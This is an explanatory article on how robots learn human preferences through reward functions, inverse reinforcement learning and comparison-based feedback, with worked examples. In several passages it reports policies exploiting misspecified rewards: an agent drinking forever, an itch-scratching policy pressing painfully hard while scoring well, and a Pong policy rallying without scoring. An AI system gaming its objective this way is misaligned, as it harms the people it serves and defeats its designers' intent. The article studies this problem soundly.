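# How robots learn human preferences from demonstrations, feedback and reinforcement learning

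## Reward functions, and how a robot reads a human choice

Reward learning is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a robot works out what a person wants from the tasks they demonstrate, the options they pick, and the pushes, scores and spoken instructions they give. The robot stores the result as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state or action, and then acts to maximize the total. The field exists because most people who will live or work with robots cannot write such a rule, and those who can often get it wrong.

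Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. The user wants the coffee to arrive and the laptop to stay dry, and probably cares how far the cup tilts and how close the arm comes to people. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulate this scene in *Asking Smarter Questions* with a seven-jointed arm, and describe each moment by four relevant measurements: the horizontal distance to the laptop, the height above the table, the horizontal distance to a person nearby, and how upright the cup is.

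### States, policies and rewards

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, here the angles of the joints and the positions of the cup and laptop. An action is a movement command. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

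The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward twenty steps away keeps 82% of its value, compared with about 1% when γ is 0.8. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that discounting is mathematically necessary because a run without end would otherwise have an infinite return. The standard model of a task in this field is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transitions, starting states, a discount factor and a reward function.

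Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high expected return under a given reward function. The algorithm starts with a poor policy, runs it (usually in a simulator), records the rewards, and shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher returns. It may repeat this millions of times. It has no instructions on how to move and no access to the designer's intent, only the rewards, so it favours a policy with a high return even if the policy earns it in a way the designer didn't intend.

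Most work on learning from people assumes a linear reward. A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour that may matter to the user, a reward weight measures how much that feature counts, and the reward is the weighted sum of the features, R = w·φ. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) gives formulas for two features of the coffee task. The laptop feature is 0.3 metres minus the horizontal distance between the gripper and the laptop, or zero if that distance is more than 0.3 metres. The tilt feature is zero when the cup points straight up and rises to 1 when it lies on its side.

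Suppose delivery adds 2 to the reward, the laptop feature has weight −1 and tilt has weight −3, with no discounting. Carrying the cup level around the laptop gives a reward of 2. Carrying it level along the straight line puts the cup 0.1 metres from the laptop for five steps. Each of those steps adds 0.2 to the laptop feature, for a total of 1.0, so the reward is 2 − 1 = 1 and the detour is better. But if the detour forced the arm to tilt the cup by a total of 0.5, its reward would fall to 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the straight line would be better. Most users could not give numerical values for the weights that determine these trade-offs.

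### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

The most faithful reward for the coffee task might be 1 if the cup arrives and the laptop is dry, and 0 otherwise. But an arm that starts out moving at random will almost never earn the 1, so it learns almost nothing. Designers therefore add rewards for partial progress, which is called shaping, and they mostly do it by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues asked research teams how they had arrived at the rewards in their driving papers. All eight teams that described their process had written a linear reward and then adjusted it until the car drove as they wanted.

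Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design a reward for a toy problem called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at every step, and its score is the number of steps out of 200 on which it is not hungry. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. A correct reward is 1 when the agent is fed and 0 when it is hungry, and every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of the participants shaped their rewards.

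More than half of the participants (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy fails at the task in at least some layouts. 83% of the rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but 47% worked when they were in opposite corners. A reward tuned for a coffee-carrying arm on a single table could likewise fail on a different table.

The transcripts suggest a cause. About 83% of participants gave higher rewards to the conditions they ranked as better, but the algorithm adds up rewards over time. One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for fed and not thirsty. The best policy under those rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever. Every step there gives a reward of 0.3, while a trip to the food risks a long walk back, hungry and thirsty, at −1 a step.

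Trial and error also fitted rewards to the algorithm being used. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did far better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate computer experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by the performance they produced with a discount factor γ of 0.99, and again with γ = 0.8. The rank correlation was 0.07, so the two rankings were almost unrelated.

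This was one toy task and one hour's work, and the "experts" were mostly doctoral students, with seven undergraduates among them. But a more experienced group also struggled with a harder task. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), eleven practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, set the eight reward weights of a simulated moon lander to match a domain expert's preferences. Five of them saw only the returns that their weights gave to pairs of recorded landings. After 50 adjustments on average, their rewards produced landers that reached the pad 20% of the time. The other six also saw a running score of how well their reward agreed with the expert's choice in each pair, and their landers succeeded 63% of the time. Seeing how their rewards compared with the expert's recorded choices helped, though with groups this small the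 true gap could be much narrower or wider.

Language models can now write reward functions in place of people. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes reward code, trains a policy on it and revises the code. It describes the resulting rewards as typically far better than human-written ones, as measured by benchmark score. Improving the reward code to raise that score does not help with preferences that the score leaves out. For example, one policy trained to scratch a patient's itch earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, yet at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

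Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that robots should treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. If a written reward is only evidence, other things people do can be evidence too.

### A choice from a set of options

The idea behind most of the field is that a human signal is a choice. The person had several options and took one, and people tend to take options they like. The noisily rational model makes this exact. The probability that a person chooses option c is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

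P(c) = exp(β × R(c)) / (the sum of exp(β × R) over all the options)

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably a person picks the better option. Suppose the user chooses between the detour, with reward 2, and the straight line, with reward 1. At β = 0, the user picks the detour 50% of the time. At β = 1, the probability is e² / (e² + e¹), or 73%, and at β = 5 it is 99.3%. If the user can also leave the cup where it stands, with reward 0, the probabilities at β = 1 become 67% for the detour, 24% for the straight line and 9% for leaving the cup.

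*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the exponential rule from the assumption that a person's choices come, on average, within a fixed margin of the best reward. Of the many patterns of choice that fit this assumption, the exponential rule has maximum entropy, meaning that it adds the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin gives a smaller β.

With two options, A and B, the formula becomes

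P(A over B) = exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 for paired comparisons, which also underlies chess ratings. The second form shows that the probabilities depend only on the difference in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of both routes changes nothing. β and the weights affect the probabilities only through their product, so doubling every weight and halving β leaves them the same. Researchers therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether a person is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones. They have to fix the scale by convention. Merker and colleagues, for example, limit the length of the weight vector to 1.

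The formula gives the probability of a choice under a known reward function, but the robot has to infer the reward function from the choice. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reward function given a choice is proportional to the probability of the choice under that reward function times the reward function's prior probability. For example, the robot might start with equal probabilities for two hypotheses, that the user minds about the laptop (weight −1) and that the user does not (weight 0). Under the second hypothesis, both routes earn 2, so the user picks each with probability 50%. If the user picks the detour, then at β = 1 the probability that they mind rises from 50% to 59%, and three such choices in a row raise it to 76%. At β = 5, one choice raises it to 67% and three raise it to 89%.

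A high β also leads the robot to draw a stronger wrong conclusion from a user's mistake. If the user does mind but picks the straight line by mistake, a robot that assumes β = 1 lowers its estimate of the probability that the user minds to 35%, while one that assumes β = 5 lowers it to about 1%. The model's main weakness is that people also err in ways that no value of β describes.

If a person is perfectly reliable, each choice imposes a hard constraint that the reward of the chosen option is at least as high as that of every other option. For a linear reward, a comparison between two trajectories divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side, but many possible weights usually remain.

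### The same formula for pushes, stops and sentences

Jeon and colleagues extended the formula from comparisons, where the options are explicit, to signals where they are not, such as a push or a sentence. Their method needs a choice set, meaning everything the person could have done instead, and a grounding, which translates each option into robot trajectories. The grounding is necessary because a push or a sentence has no reward of its own.

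For a demonstration, the choice set is every trajectory the person could have shown. A user who guides the cup round the laptop has in effect chosen that route over all the others. For a correction, in which the user pushes the moving arm away from the laptop, the set is every push the user could have given at that moment. The grounding bends the planned trajectory smoothly to follow the push, keeping both endpoints fixed, and the robot infers that the user prefers the bent trajectory to those that other pushes would have produced.

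An emergency stop is a choice between pressing the button and doing nothing. The robot interprets pressing it as choosing the trajectory so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing as choosing the rest of the planned run. Suppose the arm is moving along the straight line and has not yet come within 0.3 metres of the laptop when the user presses stop. Standing still earns 0, while finishing the run would earn 2 for delivery plus the laptop weight times 1.0. If the user is reliable, pressing stop shows that their laptop weight is −2 or below, whereas a comparison in which they chose the detour over the straight line would have shown only that the weight is not positive.

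That conclusion depends on the robot assuming the right choice set. If a user presses stop because they expect to restart the arm on a better route, they have really compared the straight line with the detour, and −2 is far too negative. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes an implicit choice set, and that a robot that assumes the wrong one may infer the wrong reward.

Sentences fit the same scheme. The choice set is everything the user might have said, and each sentence corresponds to all the trajectories that comply with it. An arm that never moves complies with "keep away from the laptop", but a user who wanted that would have said "stay put", so the robot can treat this meaning as less likely. People praise or blame a run by comparing it with what they expected, so the robot can interpret blame to mean that the expected run was better than the actual one.

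Because all these signals share one formula, a robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each type. This assumes that the signals are independent given the reward. The shared formula also lets researchers study which type of signal to request first. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most informative at the start, and comparisons were better for fine-tuning later. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. Demonstrations narrowed down the weights most when there were five signals of each type, but comparisons did so when signals were unlimited.

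Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, use a different list of signals, which leaves out stops and adds numerical ratings and descriptions. In a description, a person assigns a value to a kind of situation rather than to a particular run. They generated all their feedback by computer, so their results don't show how much effort it takes a person to give feedback.

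Merker and colleagues provide some direct evidence on effort. They compared questionnaire scores from twelve people who answered comparisons with those from twelve others who corrected a robot arm by guiding it by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for the comparisons and 31.7 for the hand-guided demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for the comparisons and 24.2 for the demonstrations, a difference that could be due to chance, so comparisons seem to reduce physical effort more than mental effort. The other demands listed in the table are judgements about what each channel requires.

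| Channel | What the person does | What the robot infers | What it costs the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Guides the arm through the whole task | This route beats every other route the person could have shown | Physical effort, and some skill at moving the arm |
| Comparison | Watches two runs and picks one | The chosen run has the higher reward | Little per answer, but it takes many answers |
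| Rating | Gives a run a score | Roughly how high the reward of that run is | One number, on a scale the person must keep steady |
| Praise or blame | Approves or disapproves of a run | The run was better or worse than the person expected | One word or button press |
| Correction | Pushes the arm during a run | The altered route beats those that other pushes would have produced | A short effort, within reach of a moving arm |
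| Emergency stop | Presses a button | Standing still from here on beats finishing the run | One press, but constant attention |
| Language | Says what to do or avoid | Runs that fit the sentence beat runs that fit other things the person could have said | A few words, chosen with some care |

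## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour, usually from a handful of demonstrations. It reverses reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and searches for good behaviour. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) then worked out which rewards are compatible with a given policy.

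### What a demonstrated action rules out

Suppose the user demonstrates a task perfectly by their own standard. At every step, the action they took must then be at least as good as each action they passed over. With a linear reward, every passed-over action gives one inequality on the reward weights:

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

Here a is the action the user took in state s, b is an alternative, and μ(s, a) lists the discounted total of each feature that the robot can expect if it takes a and then follows the user's policy. Like a reliable user's choice between two trajectories, each inequality rules out part of the space of possible weights. Ng and Russell proved that the weights satisfying all of these inequalities, over all states and actions, are exactly those under which the policy is optimal. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this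 set the behavioural equivalence class of the policy, and calculate it for a world of six cells:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Goal (white) | Grey | White |
| Bottom | White | White | White |

The agent moves up, down, left or right, and the run ends at the goal. Each white cell gives a reward of w and each grey cell a reward of g, and the discount factor is 0.9. The user's policy avoids the grey cell. From the top right, it goes down, left, left and up, taking four moves instead of the two needed along the top row.

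A demonstration from the top right shows that the detour is at least as good as the direct route:

w + 0.9w + 0.81w + 0.729w + 0.656w ≥ w + 0.9g + 0.81w

This simplifies to 2.539w ≥ g. The demonstration also shows that w is zero or negative, because if w were positive, the agent would get more reward by staying on white cells forever than by finishing. All the other inequalities for this policy follow from these two, so this one demonstration is enough to determine the whole equivalence class. For example, if a white cell has a reward of −1, the grey cell has a reward of −2.539 or lower.

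A demonstration from the bottom middle cell gives much less information. The user goes left and then up, but could have gone up and then left. Both routes take two moves, so the choice shows only that g is no higher than w. The grey cell might cost 1, the same as a white one.

The difference matters when the robot starts somewhere new. Suppose the user's true weights are −1 for white and −3 for grey, but a robot that has seen only the weaker demonstration settles on −1 and −2. From the top right, it calculates a return of −3.61 for the direct route and −4.10 for the detour, so it crosses the grey cell. Under the true weights, the direct route returns −4.51 and the detour still returns −4.10. The robot's regret, which is the true reward lost by following the learned policy instead of the best one, is therefore 0.41.

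In the coffee task, the grey cell corresponds to the space above the laptop. If the safe route is as short as the risky one, a demonstration shows that the user prefers to avoid the laptop, but not how much farther they would go to avoid it. To show that, the user has to demonstrate from a position where avoiding the laptop makes the route longer. Machine teaching studies how to choose such examples.

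### Why the reward stays ambiguous

Even the stronger demonstration is consistent with infinitely many rewards. The grey weight could be −3 or −100, and doubling both weights doesn't change which routes are best. An all-zero reward also satisfies the inequalities, because every route earns 0 and so every policy is optimal. No number of further demonstrations can rule it out. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed because the data do not determine a unique answer.

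Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward that separates the user's policy most sharply from worse ones, which linear programming can find efficiently. This excludes the all-zero reward, but it is a tie-breaking rule that the demonstrations themselves don't support.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. As Brown and Niekum point out, a robot that stays in the same world can adopt any reward in the equivalence class and behave as well as the user, as long as that reward doesn't score good and bad routes equally. The ambiguity matters if the robot moves to a larger room, where the detour takes ten more moves than the direct route. It should now cross the grey cell if the grey weight is −3 and still go around if the weight is −100, but it can't infer from the original demonstration which weight is right.

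### Matching features without knowing the reward

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed how a robot can perform as well as the user without determining which reward is correct. A policy's expected return is the reward weights times its expected feature totals. If the robot's policy has the same feature totals as the user's, both earn the same expected return under any weights, including the user's unknown ones. If the totals are within a distance ε, the expected returns differ by at most ε, provided the weight vector has length 1 or less.

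Their algorithm keeps a list of policies, starting with a random one. In each round, it finds the weights under which the user beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, runs reinforcement learning with those weights, and adds the resulting policy to the list. It stops when no weights give the user a margin of more than ε. The designer can inspect the policies and pick one, or let the robot draw one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that make the average feature totals match the user's.

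Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of demonstrations this requires depends on the number of features, not the number of states. Their bound is very conservative. With four features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a maximum return of 10, the bound is about 16,000 demonstrations to be 95% sure of coming within 0.5 of the user's return.

In practice, much less demonstration can be enough. One researcher drove a simulated car on a highway for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced all five recognizably. The learned weight for collisions was +0.23 when the driver hit as many cars as possible and −0.08 when the driver was careful. There was no true reward to score the results against, and the researchers chose each final policy by inspection.

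Feature matching is also ambiguous, because different behaviours can produce the same totals. If the arm passes the laptop at an average distance of 20 cm in the user's demonstrations, a policy that always passes at 20 cm matches them, and so does one that passes at 10 cm half the time and 30 cm the other half.

### Maximum entropy: one update, worked through

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved this by spreading probability over paths as evenly as the demonstrated feature averages allow. When actions have certain outcomes, the result is the noisily rational model, with whole paths as the options and β absorbed into the weights:

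P(path) = exp(w · f(path)) / Z

Here f(path) lists the feature totals of the path, and Z is the sum of the exponentials over all paths. The learner looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. To find them, it compares each feature's average in the demonstrations with its average under the model, and raises that feature's weight if the demonstrations' average is higher.

Suppose the arm can pass 10, 20 or 30 cm from the laptop, this distance is the only feature, and its current weight is 0.1 per centimetre.

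| Distance | Reward | Exponential of reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 1 | 2.7 | 9% |
| 20 cm | 2 | 7.4 | 24% |
| 30 cm | 3 | 20.1 | 67% |

The model's expected distance is therefore 25.8 cm. If the user's demonstrations average 28 cm, the gap is about 2.2 cm and the weight should rise. With a step size of 0.01, the first update raises the weight to about 0.12 and the expected distance to 26.6 cm. Further updates raise the weight to 0.17, where the expected distance is 28 cm and the widest path has a probability of 83%. If the demonstrations had averaged 22 cm, the first update would have lowered the weight.

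If every demonstration passed at 30 cm, the weight would rise without limit, because the model always gives some probability to the closer paths. A penalty on large weights prevents this.

A real task has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues get the same averages by working backwards from the goal to find how probable each action is in each state, then forwards from the start to find how often the model visits each state. When each action has only one possible outcome, the search can't get stuck at a local maximum, so small steps that improve the fit lead to the best weights.

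Course slides from the University of Washington (2020) show the method applied to a task similar to the coffee task, in which an arm must hold a cup upright and not move it above electronics. The example uses about 95 yes-or-no features, including ranges of distance to each object, ranges of gripper angle, and whether an object is electronic. An arm can move in infinitely many ways, so the method learns the weights on a limited set of sampled paths and then refines the chosen path.

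### Keeping every reward that might be right

Maximum entropy IRL returns one set of weights without indicating how sure the robot should be of them. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) instead give every possible reward a probability and update it by Bayes' rule. They apply the noisily rational model to single actions, so the probability of an action is proportional to exp(α × Q), where Q is the return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards, and α serves as the rationality parameter.

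In the six-cell grid, we can fix the white weight at −1 and assume that the user is perfectly reliable and that every grey weight from −5 to 0 is equally probable at first. The weaker demonstration rules out values above −1. The values from −5 to −1 remain equally probable, with a mean of −3. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy for the mean reward also has the lowest expected regret. A robot starting at the top right should therefore act as if the grey weight were −3 and take the detour.

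The conclusion depends on the prior. If the robot had started with the range from −3 to 0, the mean would be −2 and the robot would cross the grey cell. A designer can use the prior to supply knowledge that the demonstrations lack, for example that most states have a reward near zero and a few goals have a high one. Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's tie-breaking rule amounts to picking the most probable reward under a particular prior that favours rewards near zero.

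Bayesian IRL takes a lot of computation. The original algorithm takes a random walk through possible rewards, visiting the more probable ones more often, and has to update the optimal policy whenever the old one stops being optimal. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a sampler that moves through the values of actions instead. Each step takes less computation, and the method also works in continuous spaces, which a robot arm needs.

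Modelling single actions and modelling whole paths can assign different probabilities to the same route. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the goal, and two of them share their first stretch. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The single-action model splits the probability evenly at the first fork, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get one quarter each, although the user has no reason to prefer the separate route.

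Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They learned weights for 22 features, such as road type and turns, from a fifth of the usable trips, and predicted the routes of the other 7,403. The maximum entropy predictions shared 78.8% of their distance with the drivers' routes, compared with 77.3% for the single-action model. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%. Learning the drivers' preferences noticeably improved the predictions, but the choice between the two IRL models made little difference to this score.

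### When to infer a reward and when to copy

A robot can also learn from demonstrations without a reward. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to output the action the person took in each situation, just as an image classifier learns to output labels. It needs no reinforcement learning or practice.

A cloned policy can fail in situations unlike the demonstrations. If someone moves the laptop to the other side of the table, the policy may carry the cup straight over it. A robot that has learned a negative weight for being near the laptop can plan a new route, but only if it has learned the right feature. If the laptop never moved during the demonstrations, a preference for the left side of the table would explain them equally well.

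Inferring a reward can also reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Abbeel and Ng tested this on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, which they divided into 64 regions with one reward weight each. Their algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while copying the expert needed far more. The copying policy could learn what to do in a cell only from demonstrations that passed through it, whereas the IRL algorithm had only 64 weights to learn. The test favored IRL because the features matched the true reward exactly and the algorithm could solve the task for any reward it tried.

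Outside such a test, that last step can take a great deal of computation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that most IRL algorithms alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy, so they repeat some form of reinforcement learning many times. Copying takes less computation and suits cases where demonstrations are plentiful and the robot will work in much the same conditions. IRL is worth the extra computation when conditions will change, or when demonstrations are scarce and the robot can practise.

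### Neural networks in place of listed features

The early methods relied on features listed by a designer. In about 2016, researchers began to use neural networks that calculate the reward directly from images or joint positions. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) traces these methods back to the maximum entropy formula. The main obstacle was Z, the sum over all paths, which nobody can calculate exactly for a moving arm.

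Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, estimates Z from paths that a policy generates. The algorithm divides the exponential of each path's reward by the probability that the policy would produce that path, then averages these ratios. It also trains the policy on the current reward, so the policy produces more of the high-reward paths that contribute most to Z.

Finn and other colleagues then showed that this procedure can take the form of a generative adversarial network. One network generates paths, and a second, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a given path came from the person:

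D = p / (p + q)

Here p is the path's probability under the learned reward, exp(R)/Z, and q is its probability under the robot's policy. If p is 0.3 and q is 0.1, the discriminator's output D is 0.75. Training the discriminator to distinguish the person's paths from the robot's adjusts the reward, and the policy learns to produce paths like the person's. Adversarial IRL, by Fu, Luo and Levine, applies the same idea to single actions, because estimates for whole paths vary too much from sample to sample.

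These methods were rarely used on real robots. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues point out in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) that the methods can need thousands of practice runs. Training is also unstable, because the reward keeps changing while the policy tries to maximize it.

### IRL on real arms and vehicles

Han and colleagues' system, MPAIL2, learned to pick up and place an object with a real robot arm from ten demonstrations and under 40 minutes of training. It receives the camera images and joint readings from the demonstrations, but not the actions. It learns to predict how its movements change what it observes, and trains a reward that scores the changes seen in the demonstrations higher than those it produces itself. Before each movement, it simulates many short plans and favours those with the highest predicted return.

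They trained the system three times on each task and compared it with a strong form of behaviour cloning, which, unlike the system, received the actions. In one version of the pushing task, both methods saw only images from a fixed external camera.

| Task | MPAIL2, best saved version | MPAIL2, final version | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 100% | 62% | 94% |
| Pick up and place an object | 82% | 68% | 12% |
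| Put a mug on a plate | 55% | 35% | 34% |
| Push a block, external camera only | 63% | 59% | 26% |

Han and colleagues identified the best version by testing the saved versions afterwards. A robot in someone's home would have no such test, so the final version is the fairer guide. Judged by final versions, IRL was far better at picking and placing and at pushing from a single camera view, about equal on the mug task, and worse at ordinary pushing. A reinforcement learning method that had both rewards and action-labelled demonstrations never succeeded with the same amount of practice, though it might have with more.

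In the first few minutes of practice, the robot carried on with the demonstrated motion even after missing the object, as the cloned policy did. After about ten minutes, it had learned to try the grasp again.

Reusing the trained networks for a related task, pushing the block in the opposite direction, made learning faster but not more dependable. The robot's best version reached 90% after 20 minutes with reuse, compared with 88% after 50 minutes from scratch. The final versions scored 64% with reuse and 80% without it.

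All of these were tabletop tasks, and a person put the objects back between runs. The scores measure skill rather than preference. A block counts as pushed once it crosses a line, whatever route the arm takes, so the results don't show whether the method could learn how much room a user wants the arm to leave around a laptop.

Other recent methods are designed to learn more from imperfect demonstrations. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes Masked IRL, which uses a language model to identify the parts of the scene that matter for the task, so that the reward doesn't depend on coincidences in the demonstrations. Another method in the survey learns from demonstrations that people gave under restrictions. It infers how much progress each state represents, so the robot can reach the goal in a better way than the person could show.

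For off-road vehicles, the usual aim is to learn a cost map, which gives each patch of ground a cost, or negative reward. *TADPO* (2026) cites earlier work that used neural IRL to learn such costs from expert driving. In *Trailblazer*, Viswanath, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) learned a cost map from satellite and laser data by adjusting it until a route planner reproduced the expert's routes, and tested the result on real terrain. This requires a planner that lets the learning algorithm trace errors back to the map.

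*Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) removes that restriction and learns from 1,130 km of recorded driving and measurements of slope and height. On a Clearpath Warthog, a large wheeled robot, its routes were within 5.5% of the length of human routes. Drivers consider more than length, so this figure is weak evidence of whether the robot has learned to avoid the same ground as people.

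## Learning from comparisons between two behaviours

Inverse reinforcement learning depends on someone who can demonstrate the task well, and few people can do that with a robot arm. To demonstrate the coffee task, the user has to steer seven joints while keeping the cup level, and the result may reflect the controls more than what the user wants. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) attributes poor demonstrations to awkward remote control, the number of joints and people's cognitive limits. In preference-based reward learning, the robot shows the user two runs, and the user picks the better one. This is easier because people can often recognize a good run that they could not have produced.

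The drawback of a comparison is that it contains little information. It gives one answer about two whole runs, whereas a demonstration shows what the user chose at every step. Much of the research is therefore about which pairs of runs to show the user.

### The training loop

Researchers had learned rewards from comparisons before 2017, but on small problems or with features listed by hand. The standard modern version comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The system cuts clips of one to two seconds from the runs of a policy that starts untrained, and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks one clip, calls the two equal, or says they can't compare them. The system discards the pairs that the person can't compare. A neural network then learns to assign rewards so that the chosen clips have higher totals than the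 rejected ones. Reinforcement learning improves the policy under this learned reward, and the improved policy supplies new clips for the person to compare.

The network learns by minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss, which for each answer is

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected)

where P is the Bradley-Terry probability with β set to 1. Suppose the network gives clip A a total of 1 and clip B a total of 2. It then predicts that the user will pick A with probability 27%. If the user does pick A, the loss is 1.31, and training raises A's total and lowers B's. If the user picks B, the loss is only 0.31 and the adjustment is smaller. The adjustment also changes the network's predictions for similar clips, so a few hundred answers can shape the reward for millions of situations.

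Pressing the wrong key by accident could produce a large loss. If B's total is higher by 10, for example, choosing A gives a loss of 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of either answer then never falls below 5%, and the same mistake gives a loss of 3.

They hired contractors, gave them a task description of one or two sentences, and collected these numbers of comparisons:

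| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Close to reinforcement learning with the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning in most games, but no progress past the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a simulated hopping robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg by a simulated two-legged robot | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
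| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the time |

The last three tasks are the most informative because nobody had a reward function for them. The backflips took less than an hour of human time. However, the researchers themselves gave the feedback for these three tasks and for two of the eight robot tasks. They also trained each of the eight only once with human answers. Depending on the robot task, a human answer was between half as useful and just as useful as an answer the computer generated from the true reward. But in a task with a four-legged robot, human answers worked better than the computer's, apparently because the contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

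Further tests used computer-generated answers to find which parts of the method mattered. When all the questions came at the start of training, the policy later reached situations that the reward network had not been trained to evaluate. In the game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from numerical scores for each clip, because the scores varied widely in size. In the Atari games, neither approach was consistently better.

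Christiano and colleagues also tried to choose informative questions. They trained three reward networks on different samples of the answers and showed people the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

### Choosing the question

Choosing good comparisons matters more with a physical robot, because the user may have to watch the arm carry out both runs. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method called volume removal, in which each answer reduces the weight of the candidate rewards that make it unlikely. The algorithm generates the two trajectories whose comparison it expects to remove the most weight. In a driving simulation, it approached the right reward faster than methods that didn't select their questions.

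*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) identifies a flaw in volume removal. Suppose a robot wants to learn how fast a user would like it to move, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the favourite. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second splits the range in half, but people can't see the difference. The paper also proves that showing the same trajectory twice always achieves the highest possible score for volume removal. The method works in practice only because the search usually gets stuck on a different pair before it reaches two identical trajectories.

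Their alternative is to maximize information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the reward)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 for a certain answer and 1 for a fifty-fifty one. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the user will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the user's reward. This remaining uncertainty is high when the user finds the question hard. A good question is therefore one that the user can answer easily but whose answer the robot can't predict.

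Suppose the robot is considering eight equally likely rewards, four of which favour trajectory A and four trajectory B. If the user never errs, asking which trajectory they prefer halves the candidates and yields 1 bit, so three questions that each halve the remaining candidates identify the reward. A 7–1 split yields only 0.54 bits, because the robot can already guess the answer. If the user answers wrongly 10% of the time, the answer to the 4–4 question would still have 0.47 bits of uncertainty even if the robot knew the reward, so the question yields only 0.53 bits.

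| Question | Average weight removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4–4 split, user never errs | 50% | 1 bit |
| 7–1 split, user never errs | 22% | 0.54 bits |
| 4–4 split, user errs 10% of the time | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| The same trajectory twice | 50% | 0 bits |

Volume removal gives the last question as high a score as the first. When the two trajectories are identical, each answer has a 50% probability under every reward, so the formula halves the weight of all eight candidates. Their relative weights stay the same, so the robot learns nothing. By contrast, information gain is about as high for an easy 7–1 question as for a 4–4 question that the user gets wrong one time in ten.

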